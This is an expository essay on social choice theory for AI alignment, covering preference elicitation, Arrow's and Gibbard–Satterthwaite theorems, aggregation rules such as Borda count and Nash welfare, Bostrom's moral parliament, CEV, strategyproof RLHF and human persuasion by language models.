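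Asking each person two questions can help show what they care about. Suppose half the passengers on one bus want it to go faster and half want it to go slower, and nobody minds the temperature. On a second bus, half want it warmer and half want it cooler, and nobody minds the speed. On either bus, half the passengers would agree to go faster and be slightly warmer, and half would agree to go faster and be slightly cooler. But on the first bus the same passengers would agree to both, while on the second everyone who agreed to one would refuse the other. Because the totals are the same on both buses, only each passenger's pair of answers shows whether they care about speed or temperature.

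Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person is enough for an AI to find the option with the highest average utility, but not to learn how unequally people would benefit from it. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. Asking each person one question about whether they *strongly* prefer an option also recovers this distribution, for almost any definition of "strongly".

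These results assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as speed and temperature. The AI must be able to ask about any combination of features and to draw people at random from a large population. The results also assume that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, the same kind of normalisation as in quadratic voting. So the AI can use two questions to learn whether a passenger cares more about speed than temperature, but not whether one passenger cares more about the bus than another does.

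Without these conditions, even the average can be impossible to determine. Halpern and colleagues note that under the usual models of noisy choice, two populations can give identical answers but have different average utilities. They also report bounds on how much an AI can lose by relying on one comparison from each person, when everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. The worst-case loss grows as people become more consistent in choosing what they prefer, because inconsistency gives information about how strong a preference is. People who pick coffee over tea 55% of the time probably don't care much, whereas someone who always picks coffee might care a little or a lot.

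Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose recording how long people take to answer. They use a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold for one of them. The bigger the difference in utility, the faster the evidence builds up, so quick answers suggest strong preferences. The researchers prove that a single timed choice from each of many anonymous people is enough to estimate the average strength of preference, even if the AI must estimate the threshold from the same data.

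They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one up to a year later. The method scored about 0.998 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match with people's average preferences, while a simpler method that used only the choices scored 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small because the simpler method already did well. The measure also covers only the relative importance of money and delay, not how strongly anyone felt.

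The main weakness is that the proof assumes everyone has the same threshold. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that some people are more cautious than others, and a cautious person with a strong preference can take as long to choose as a hasty person with a weak one. If the AI treats all delay as indifference, people who think carefully or read slowly will count for less.

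## Choosing the rule that combines preferences

An AI that knew exactly what everyone wants, and how much, would still need a rule for combining those preferences into one decision. Many rules treat people equally in some sense, but they differ in whether they spread benefits evenly and in what they allow a majority to do to everyone else.

### Anonymity

In social choice theory, the formal version of equal treatment is anonymity. A rule is anonymous if the result never changes when people swap ballots. If $x_i$ is person $i$'s ballot and $f$ is the rule, then

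$$f(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) = f(x_{\pi(1)}, x_{\pi(2)}, \dots, x_{\pi(n)})$$

for every way $\pi$ of reordering the people. Weights based on wealth fail this test, because swapping a billionaire's ballot with a gardener's could change the result. Elections to the American Senate fail it too, since a ballot from Wyoming has more effect than one from California.

Very different rules can be anonymous. Majority vote and two-thirds majority vote both are. Drawing one person's name from a hat and following their ballot is anonymous too, because swapping ballots leaves every option with the same chance. So is a rule that picks whatever the fewest people want, or one that makes the cars drive fast regardless of the ballots. Anonymity also concerns only how ballots count, not how the outcome treats people, so a majority could vote to enslave everyone else under an anonymous rule.

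### Majority rule between two options

With only two options, a few more conditions are enough to single out majority rule. The mathematician Kenneth May proved this in 1952, and Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, describe it as a result that people often cite as a general argument for majority rule. Besides anonymity, May required three things:

- The rule gives a result, possibly a tie, for every set of ballots.
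- The rule is neutral between the options, so if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too.
- The rule is positively responsive, meaning that if an option is tied or ahead and someone moves towards it, it wins.

Suppose fifty people vote for fast cars and fifty for slow ones. Anonymity means that only these totals matter. Switching everyone's vote leaves the totals at fifty each, so by neutrality the result must be a tie. If one person then moves from slow to fast, fast wins, and more people joining that side can't change the result. So the side with more votes always wins.

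Neutrality is the easiest of these conditions to doubt. If the choice is between rebuilding civilisation and waiting a year, only waiting leaves room to change course. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), as Yudkowsky first described it, needs more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, so it isn't neutral. The theorem also assumes that ballots show only which side people are on, but an AI that knows how much they care could use that information too.

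### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

With three options, majority rule can fail to give an answer. The standard example, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, has three voters.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. An AI could hold the votes one after another, but then whoever sets the order picks the winner. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if C faces A first, B wins.

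Cycles are unavoidable when people divide something by majority vote. If Xannon, Yancy and Zaire vote on how to split their pie, an equal split loses to a proposal that Yancy and Zaire take half each. Xannon can then offer Yancy 60% and keep 40%, and Zaire, left with nothing, can offer Xannon half. Whatever the current split, two of the three can do better by taking the third person's share. An AI that distributes most of the world's resources faces the same problem with eight billion people.

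The economist Kenneth Arrow showed, while still a graduate student, that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He looked for a rule that would take everyone's rankings and return a ranking for the whole group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
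3. **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks A against B depends only on how people rank A against B, not on what they think of C.
5. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

With three or more options and at least two people, no rule meets all five. An anonymous rule can't have a dictator, since swapping the dictator's ballot with somebody else's would change the result. So an AI that weights people equally and doesn't use a lottery has to give up one of the other four.

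Hardly anyone wants to give up the Pareto condition. Giving up unrestricted domain works when people's preferences happen to follow certain patterns. For example, if everyone has a favourite speed for the cars and likes other speeds less the further they are from it, majority preferences don't cycle, and the median favourite speed wins. But an AI can't rely on preferences following such a pattern when it decides who gets what.

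The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others reply that Arrow's requirements were too strict. He allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, but a rule that can compare strengths of preference between people can avoid the impossibility. An AI can also often make a decision without a complete ranking of every possible future.

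Arrow's theorem doesn't determine which condition to drop, so somebody still has to decide. In a related point, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025) that combining people's views moves moral commitments rather than avoiding them, often to places where they are harder to see.

### What is equal under each rule

Suppose an AI can either give each of a hundred people 2 units of benefit, or give 3 units to fifty of them and 1 to the rest. Everyone gets 0 if the AI does nothing, and a unit is worth the same to everybody. Both options add up to 200 units, so they rank equally under Bentham's sum.

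| Rule | What each person has equally | Choice | Arrow condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | One vote per pair | Tie | Social ordering |
| Borda count | The same set of points to award | Tie | Independence |
| Nash welfare | The same effect from doubling their gain | 2 for everyone | Independence, because gains depend on a third outcome |
| Maximal lottery | One vote per pair | Any mixture of the two | Social ordering, because it returns a lottery |
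| Random dictatorship | One ticket | Each option with 50% probability | Non-dictatorship, although chance picks the dictator |
| Proportional shares | One hundredth of the total | 2 for everyone | Social ordering, because people use their shares separately |

If just one more person, a 51st, would get 3 units, the ties break, and majority voting, the Borda count, the maximal lottery and the plain sum all favour the unequal option.

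**The Borda count** gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. With three options, a first choice gets 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0. The rule tends to favour compromises. Suppose 51 people rank the speeds fast, medium, slow, and 49 rank them medium, slow, fast. Fast wins a majority vote, but medium wins the Borda count by 149 points to 102. Halpern and colleagues note the common criticism that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The rule matters for today's chatbots because a common way of training them on people's judgments behaves much like a Borda count.

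The main weakness of the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a person ranks it above another option, is that adding a near-duplicate can change the winner. When sixty people prefer fast cars and forty prefer slow ones, fast wins by 60 points to 40. Suppose someone adds a third option, "very slightly slower than slow", which everybody likes a little less than slow. The sixty rank it last and the forty rank it second. Fast then gets 120 points and slow gets 140, so the forty win. This is a serious problem because an AI can describe almost any plan in thousands of slightly different versions.

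**Nash welfare**, after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's gains instead of adding them:

$$N = (u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)\cdots(u_n - d_n),$$

where $d_i$ is what person $i$ gets if there is no agreement. In the example, each pair of people contributes 2 × 2 = 4 under the equal option and 3 × 1 = 3 under the unequal one, so the AI gives everyone 2. It would keep doing so until at least 64 of the hundred stood to get 3 units. Multiplying one person's utilities by five multiplies every option's score by five, so a utility monster has no more influence than anyone else.

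However, the result depends heavily on the baseline $d_i$. If Ann and Bob are dividing 10 units and would both have nothing without a deal, the product is largest when each gets 5. If Ann would have 4 without a deal, the product is largest when she gets 7 and Bob gets 3. An AI that used people's present wealth as the baseline would preserve much of today's inequality, even though it weighted everyone's gains equally. And if someone can't gain at all, like the Bob who won't accept any AI that leaves heretics unpunished, every option scores zero at best.

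Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, study Nash welfare as a way of settling conflicts between moral theories in one person's mind, but the mathematics also applies to groups of people. They prove that with two camps and two options, and with each camp's gains measured from the option it likes less, the lottery that maximises Nash welfare is the same as random dictatorship. With the hundred car owners, the AI chooses the probability $p$ of fast cars that maximises $p^{60}(1-p)^{40}$, which is 60%. So unlike maximising a sum, maximising Nash welfare can select a fair lottery over a certain win for one side, but the result doesn't depend on how much each camp cares.

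A third option can change that. If both camps think a medium speed is 70% as good as their favourite, the AI picks medium for certain. Even so, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that adding up is the better approach for moral theories.

**A maximal lottery** picks an option at random, using probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it on average. To compare two lotteries, the AI draws an option from each and counts by how many votes people prefer one to the other. In Condorcet's example, A, B and C each get a probability of one third. The method also handles duplicate options well, because they share one probability and don't affect the other options. But an option that beats every other in a majority vote gets 100%, so a minority of 49% has no more protection than under ordinary majority rule.

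**Random dictatorship** does give the 49% a chance, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. But in the example, the fifty people who would get 3 units would choose the unequal option if picked, and the others would choose the equal one. The first group would therefore get 2.5 units on average and the second only 1.5, even though everyone is equally likely to be picked. The rule also ignores compromises. If half the people love A and hate B, the other half love B and hate A, and everyone thinks C is nearly as good as their favourite, it will never choose C.

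**Proportional shares** work best for things the AI can split up. Dividing 200 units equally among 100 people gives each person 2, and people can then trade. When the AI can't split individual decisions, it can divide a series of them proportionally. If the same sixty people disagree with the same forty about ten separate matters, majority rule lets the sixty decide all ten, while proportionality gives them six and the forty the other four. The two sides still have to settle who decides which matters, and several small decisions can't balance one very large one.

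### Protecting the losing side

In ordinary politics, majorities seldom do the worst they can to minorities. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg suggests that one reason is the risk of civil war. A majority that only slightly favors persecuting the other 49% of a country won't take that risk. An all-powerful AI would remove it, so under majority rule 51% of people could have the rest tortured even if they only slightly favored doing so.

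Adding up utilities is not automatically safer. Cederborg's example is someone who wants exactly one future and finds every other equally worthless. Suppose the AI uses variance normalisation, which gives everyone's utilities the same spread. With $N$ possible futures, this person's favourite is about $\sqrt{N}$ units above the rest, while someone who likes half the futures and dislikes the other half has a gap of only 2. The fanatic therefore outvotes 8.2 billion ordinary people once there are more than about $3 \times 10^{20}$ possible futures, and even 22 books can be arranged on a shelf in more ways than that. Range normalisation avoids this by setting the gap between each person's best and worst futures to 1.

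One remedy is a welfare floor. The AI first discards every option that leaves anyone below some minimum, then applies its usual rule to the rest. A floor of 1.5 units would rule out the unequal option in the example even if 99 of the hundred people would gain from it. The floor is still anonymous, because it is the same for everyone.

Someone has to choose the floor's level, though. A floor at 0.5 units would have permitted the unequal option, and a floor at 2.5 would have ruled out both. Checking that everyone is above the floor also requires judging how well off each person is on a common scale. It makes more sense to define the floor by things like food, health, safety and freedom from violence than by satisfaction, because a satisfaction floor would let a fanatic who is miserable unless heretics suffer block everything. That would stop the worst persecution, but the majority could still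 take everything above the floor.

Minorities could instead get veto power in proportion to their size. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (September 2026) study what they call collective consent. They ask which options society should find acceptable, and leave the choice among those to a later step. Each person reports how good every option is and marks the ones they accept. They consider three reasons for society to withhold consent from an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

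A simple approval threshold, such as half the population, deals with the first reason but can't tell scattered objections from those of a united group. For the second, they adapt a rule by the economist Hervé Moulin. A group that makes up a share $s$ of the population can block an option if

- none of its members accepts it, and
- they all prefer more than $1 - s$ of the options to it.

With ten options, a group making up 40% of the population can therefore block any of its three worst, as long as its members agree on which those are and accept none of them. Moulin showed that giving every group a larger veto would sometimes rule out every option.

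Dong and colleagues favour a version that makes an option easier to block when few people accept it. They tested several rules on five datasets covering political elections, judgments about ethical AI and moral dilemmas. The rules that break one of the three principles in theory also broke it in the data, so the failures occur outside contrived examples too.

However, the veto depends on which options are listed. If the majority adds six plans that are even worse for the 40%, only three of the ten options might be better for the 40% than a plan to confiscate their homes, and they could no longer block it. The veto also gives very small groups very little protection. One person among 8.2 billion can block a plan only if it is worse for them than practically everything else the AI could do, so a floor protects a lone heretic much better.

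### Bostrom's parliament

Another approach is to make the majority bargain. Bostrom proposed this in *Moral uncertainty* (2009) for someone who isn't sure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates trade support on different issues and then vote. In Bostrom's example, a person who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to reducing existential risks.

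Ordinary voting would give the egoists' delegates no reason to concede even that, so Bostrom has the delegates bargain as if the parliament would choose by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, but the delegates don't know this.

Arbital's account of CEV suggests using the same model for people instead of theories. Suppose 51% of people want one plan and 49% want another. Each side values its own plan at 1, the other's at 0, and a compromise at 0.9. If the majority expects to win outright, it has no reason to accept the compromise. But if the winner is chosen by a lottery weighted by votes, voting for its own plan gives the majority an expected value of only 0.51 and the minority 0.49, so both sides vote for the compromise.

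Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, work out the proposal in more detail and recommend this kind of voting because it resists majority tyranny. They also point out that a parliament deciding each matter separately can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as Condorcet's voters do. It may then make a series of choices that every delegate thinks is worse than another series it could have chosen. Holding one vote on everything at once solves this but makes the decision impossibly complicated for a human, though a superintelligence might manage it.

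### Why the starting point matters

The lottery that protects minorities also rewards people who want to hurt others. Let a share $s$ of the population want a future that is $k$ times as bad for everyone else as the best future is good. If the remaining people would all choose the best future, the lottery is worth

$$(1 - s) - sk$$

to each of them. In the earlier example, where one person in a hundred wanted to create a hell, this came to −0.01, just low enough for the others to do better by handing over everything.

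Cederborg first described this problem in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, using the example of fanatics who sincerely believe that heretics deserve to suffer. These fanatics can get the heretics punished as well as gain resources. If the worst outcome they want is 10,000 times as bad for the heretics as the best future is good, the lottery is worth −99.01 to the heretics. The heretics' delegates would then agree to a guaranteed punishment 99 times as bad as the best future is good. The more harm the fanatics want, the fewer of them are needed to make the lottery worse than nothing. At a million times as bad, about 8,200 people worldwide would be enough.

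The fanatics' own plan could never have won, because the parliament actually chooses the option with the most votes. The heretics concede only because their delegates wrongly believe a lottery will decide the outcome.

In his 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that this criticism was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from random dictatorship. He added that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He also thought that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV anyway.

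A better starting point is hard to find. Without the lottery, a solid majority of 51% again has no reason to bargain. If the starting point is a world without AI and nobody may end up worse off by their own standards, a single person like Bob can block everything. If everyone's gains are measured from the worst possible future, and that hell is bad enough, the rule gives almost no weight to the difference between heaven and nothing.

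Cederborg suggests limiting which preferences the delegates may bring. The AI would ignore any preference about another person unless it shows concern for that person's wellbeing or that person would approve of counting it. The fanatics then couldn't threaten the heretics, and a majority couldn't vote to torture a minority for fun.

This looks like the most promising repair, because it removes the threat instead of trying to limit its effect. But it is hard to say which preferences are about Steve. If he is a murderer, he may not approve of anyone's wish to lock him up. If he lives beside a river that a town wants to dam for electricity, the townspeople's wish for electricity isn't about him, although the dam would flood his house. An AI might also hurt him through something he cares about, such as his religion or the forest where he walks.

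### When people believe different things

So far the disagreements have been about what people want. They may also disagree about facts, and this can make equal weights unstable. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider people who share an AI and want an efficient compromise, meaning one that can't be improved for anybody without making it worse for someone else. Each person judges the compromise by their own beliefs. Harsanyi's theorem, which supports maximising a fixed weighted sum of utilities, assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Without that agreement, Critch and Russell prove, the weights have to change as the AI learns:

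1. The AI uses each person's own beliefs to estimate how good an action is for that person.
2. It multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that the person's beliefs gave to what the AI has since observed.

If Ann gave rain a 90% chance and Bob gave it 30%, and it rains, their equal weights become

$$0.5 \times 0.9 : 0.5 \times 0.3 = 3 : 1.$$

If it stays dry, they become 0.1 to 0.7, or 1 to 7. The effect compounds, so someone who gave a 90% chance to each of twenty independent events that all happened ends up with about 127,000 times the weight of someone who gave each of them 50%.

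People would agree to this in advance because it works like a bet that each expects to win. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. A robot that always weights them equally will cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to an even split, and no fixed pair of weights can produce it.

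They can't both be right, though. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average and would have been better off with half a cake every time. They both support the bet only because they disagree about the facts. It seems reasonable to let Alice and Bob gamble with cake, but it is much less attractive for a person to lose nearly all say over the world's future because they had a poor education and predicted badly. The rule would also fail to penalize some mistaken beliefs, since an AI can't reduce someone's weight for a wrong belief about the afterlife if nothing it observes bears on the question.

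CEV may largely avoid the problem. If the AI works out what people would want knowing everything it knows, they will have few factual disagreements left to bet on. When people's beliefs are the same, the weights don't change, and Critch and Russell's rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed-weight sum.

The result is more useful for people or countries as they are now. Critch and Russell hope that governments will be more willing to share a powerful AI, and less inclined to race each other to build one, if each expects to benefit from its own beliefs being true. They note that this works only if the owners are still willing to uphold the contract after it has settled their bets. A government that had just lost most of its weight by predicting badly would have a strong reason to back out.

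## Misreporting preferences to gain influence

When an AI combines the preferences people report, someone can sometimes get a result they like better by lying about theirs. In the example of the three people choosing between A, B and C, suppose everyone's ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Person 2, honest | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Person 2, lying | 0 | 0 | 1 |
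| Person 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| **Total if person 2 is honest** | 1 | **2.2** | 2 |
| **Total if person 2 lies** | 1 | 1.5 | **2** |

If everyone is honest, B wins. Person 2 prefers C and can make it win by rating B at 0. Any rating below 0.5 would work, so a modest exaggeration is enough. Person 2 then gains 0.3 and person 1 loses 0.8, although all three people still have the same weight.

Lying is risky if person 2 doesn't know what the others want. Suppose person 3 actually rates B at 1, A at 0.9 and C at 0. B still wins if everyone is honest, but the same lie makes A, person 2's last choice, win by 1.9 to 1.8.

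Equal budgets have the same weakness. In the earlier example of quadratic voting, the forty people who wanted slow cars spent all their credits on speed and won by 400 votes to 360. If the other sixty had known this, each could have spent 1 credit on parking and 99 on speed. They would have won parking by 60 votes to 0 and speed by about 597 to 400.

Lies can also leave everyone worse off. Under the Borda count, 51 people ranked the speeds fast, medium, slow, and 49 ranked them medium, slow, fast, so medium won. If the 51 pretend that medium is their last choice, fast wins with 102 points to 100 for slow and 98 for medium. But if the 49 expect this and pretend that slow is their favourite, slow wins with 149 points, even though all 100 people prefer medium to slow.

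### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

No clever choice of voting rule gets rid of this problem completely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. Their theorem covers any rule that

- accepts every possible ranking from each person,
- picks a single winner without using chance, and
- lets at least three different options win.

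Such a rule either has a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins, or sometimes rewards a lie. The proof supposes that lying never pays and works back to Arrow's theorem:

1. Suppose A wins, and one person then changes their ballot without moving anything from below A to above it. A must still win. If B won instead, there would be two cases. Someone who ranks A above B on both ballots, and whose true ranking is the new one, would gain by handing in the old one. Someone who ranks B above A on the old ballot, and means it, would gain by handing in the new one.
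2. To compare two options, move both to the top of every ballot without changing which of them each person prefers. One of the two must win, and by step 1 the winner depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
3. Comparing every pair this way gives a group ranking that meets Arrow's other conditions, so there must be a dictator.

If an AI weights everyone equally, no one person can always decide the outcome. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that if the AI chooses among three or more options and leaves nothing to chance, people will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard proved a version for ballots of any kind, including ratings, so asking how strongly people feel doesn't remove the incentive to misreport.

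An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training a neural network to combine the votes doesn't help either. Designers can train the network against simulated liars and measure how often the lies succeed. But in similar work on auctions, networks that looked safe in training failed when researchers searched harder for profitable lies.

In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. If nobody can ever raise their expected utility by misreporting their ranking, whatever their utilities are, the rule must be a lottery over two kinds of simpler rule: those where only one person's ballot matters, and those where only two options can ever win. An AI could, for example, draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Everyone could safely be honest, but the AI might draw two options that everybody hates. If we also require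 that an option wins for certain whenever everyone ranks it first, and there are at least three options, the only rule left is random dictatorship, which picks one person by lottery and chooses their top option. Treating people equally then means giving each person the same chance of being picked.

These theorems show that people can sometimes benefit from lying about their preferences, but not that such situations are common. One person among eight billion will hardly ever change the result, though an organised movement with a hundred million members might do so often.

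### Rules that make honesty safe

According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a rule is strategyproof if it works like a menu, where other people's reports determine which results a person can get and the rule gives that person their favourite among them. The rule in the opening example isn't strategyproof, because person 2 got B by being honest but could have got C by lying.

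Random dictatorship passes this test because a person's ballot matters only if the AI draws their name, and then they get what they asked for. But if 99 people slightly prefer a plan that would ruin the life of the hundredth, the AI carries it out 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much welfare the rule can lose in such cases. They also compared rules using people's real choices about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot answers and trolley problems. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible total welfare in these comparisons, because few choices pitted a minority with strong preferences against a majority with weak ones.

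Gibbard's results assume that people could have any preferences at all. If everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, other rules are strategyproof too, such as voting separately on each question a chatbot has to answer.

**Median rules** are strategyproof when the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, as the economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980. Suppose five passengers want to drive at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 90 miles per hour. If the AI drives at the average, 62, the last passenger can raise the speed to 84 by asking for 200. If it drives at the median, 60, asking for 200 changes nothing. That passenger could move the median only by asking for less than 60, which would slow the car down. But most decisions about an AI's values involve many things at once, so the options don't fall on one line.

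**Payments** can make honest reporting safe for any number of options. In the best-known scheme, everyone states how much money each option is worth to them, and the AI picks the option with the highest total. Each person then pays for the loss that their report causes the others. Suppose a park is worth \$30 more than a pool to Ann, while the pool is worth \$10 more to Bob and \$15 more to Carol. The park wins by \$30 to \$25, and Ann pays \$25. She gains nothing by exaggerating, since she would still get the park and pay \$25. Bob could make the pool win by claiming that it is worth \$20 more to him, but he would then pay \$15 (Ann's \$30 loss minus Carol's \$15 gain) for something worth \$10 to him.

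However, the AI is now giving equal weight to dollars instead of people. Baum points out that wealthy people may pay a lot for something they don't care much about. If \$30 matters as little to Ann as \$3 does to Bob, her mild wish for a park has beaten two stronger wishes for a pool. Giving everyone the same number of credits removes the advantage of wealth, but if people can't use the credits for anything else, they lose nothing by spending them and have no reason to be honest. If they can use the credits on other issues, the AI is back to equal budgets, which people can also exploit.

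Other schemes pay people for honest opinions that nobody can check. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions several, including Bayesian truth serum. These could work for people who rate chatbot answers for a living. They are less promising for choosing a superintelligence's values, because hardly any payment would matter to someone who thinks a lie could shape the world's future.

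### People who lie to steer an AI's training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same incentives exist when people rate a model's answers for RLHF. In the paper's model, each rater has their own weights for features such as accuracy and politeness, and scores an answer by the weighted sum of its features. Raters compare pairs of answers, with some random error, and the developer uses these comparisons to estimate the weights. A dishonest rater makes comparisons as if their weights were different.

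Suppose one rater cares only about accuracy and another only about politeness. Answer X scores 0.5 on both, while answer Y scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on politeness. If both raters are honest and their ratings are added, X wins by 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like accuracy, X gets 0 from the first rater and 0.5 from the second, so Y wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Training methods designed to help the worst-off rater can also be manipulated, because raters can pretend to be worse off than they are.

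Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single liar can reduce total welfare from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. In their example, the liar claims to care as much about one feature as all the other raters together care about another. Putting everyone on the same scale would prevent a lie this extreme, but smaller lies like person 2's would still work.

However, with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve only about $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. If a hundred raters each rate a different answer at 1, one shared compromise at 0.99, and everything else at almost 0, the compromise is worth 99 in total and any rater's favourite about 1. Random dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite. By Gibbard's result for lotteries, the only alternatives are rules limited to two options, and if there are enough possible compromises, these rules will almost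 always miss the one the raters share.

To avoid this cost, the researchers restrict the problem and use medians:

1. The developer estimates each rater's weights separately, along with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, the developer takes the median weight across raters, allowing for every value within the margins of error.
3. The developer trains the AI to do as well as possible under the least favourable of those medians.

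They call this the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that best fits a rater's answers. It assumes that an AI can adjust each feature without affecting the others. An AI could then be as polite as possible without being less accurate, so the first rater would have no reason to pretend to dislike politeness. Exaggerating a weight wouldn't help either, for the same reason that asking for 200 miles per hour doesn't help.

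The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights can leave small openings for a liar. With high probability, a rater can't gain more than a constant times

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

by lying, where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons each rater makes, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails and $\kappa$ is smaller when the comparisons cover more of what the AI could do. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. Ignoring logarithms and coverage, the loss of welfare is at most on the order of

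$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as more raters join. The second comes from errors in the estimates, and it grows with the number of raters. If the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, which is eight times as many in total.

The first term also shrinks only if the median approaches the average as raters join. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of +1 and 40% give it −3. The median is +1 and the average is −0.6, regardless of the number of raters. The AI would then do something that the majority mildly wants but the minority opposes much more strongly. The assumption about features is just as restrictive. It rules out trade-offs, such as between being helpful and being cautious, but people often disagree about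 an AI's values because they want different trade-offs.

Another way to discourage lying is to check people's answers and give less weight to those who are often wrong. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study a navigation service that asks drivers whether a road is congested and later compares their answers with data from road sensors. Drivers start with equal weights, which then change with their accuracy. Hao and Duan prove that honesty is the drivers' best strategy and that the system soon does nearly as well as if it had used only the most accurate driver's answers. But the method doesn't keep the weights equal, and it needs a correct answer to check against, which no sensor can provide for a question such as whether to care about hens.

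Hao and Duan also report that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, falsely claim to belong to a required demographic group to get better-paid work. Such false claims could distort even a well-designed poll. If a company recruits a hundred people to represent the world and relies on what they say about themselves, some places meant for members of particular groups may go to people outside those groups.

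### Changing what people want

Strategyproof rules protect against false reports, but not against someone who changes people's real preferences. Sixty of the hundred car owners want fast cars. A campaign that persuades eleven of them to prefer slow ones changes the result of a majority vote, even if everyone votes truthfully.

Whoever writes the questions can do this on a small scale. Baum describes questionnaires that are full of loaded phrases or leave out an option many people would have chosen. Such tricks work because people often have no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* that people often make up a preference on the spot from cues in the question, especially when the question is about values. If so, an AI that gives everyone's answers equal weight may be weighting reactions to its own wording rather than settled preferences.

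Propaganda works on more people at once, and gives more influence to whoever can afford it. The most extreme method is forced assimilation, in which a government might take children from a minority, forbid their language and raise them to share the majority's values. An AI that consulted them as adults would correctly record what they want. Baum adds that if digital minds had votes, someone might change the values of a million identical copies with a single cyberattack.

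Language models have made persuasion easier. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 on experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Training a model to be persuasive increased its effect by up to 51%, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* the same month that talking to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around 10 points.

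These are large effects for a single conversation, although participants in an experiment may listen more patiently than voters who can end the conversation. The models tested are now out of date, and current ones may well be more persuasive. An AI company that polls its users about what its models should value has a particular conflict of interest, because those users may already have spent hundreds of hours talking to the models.

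### Which influences are legitimate

Not all of this influence is bad. Baum counts teaching ethics as a good form of manipulating people's values, and thinks people need open debate to refine their views. An AI therefore needs some way to tell a good argument from propaganda, and counting preferences can't provide one. Suppose 70% of a country would have condemned a propaganda campaign before it began, but 70% approve of it afterwards because it worked. If the AI asks the public whether the campaign was legitimate, the answer depends on the date someone chooses for asking.

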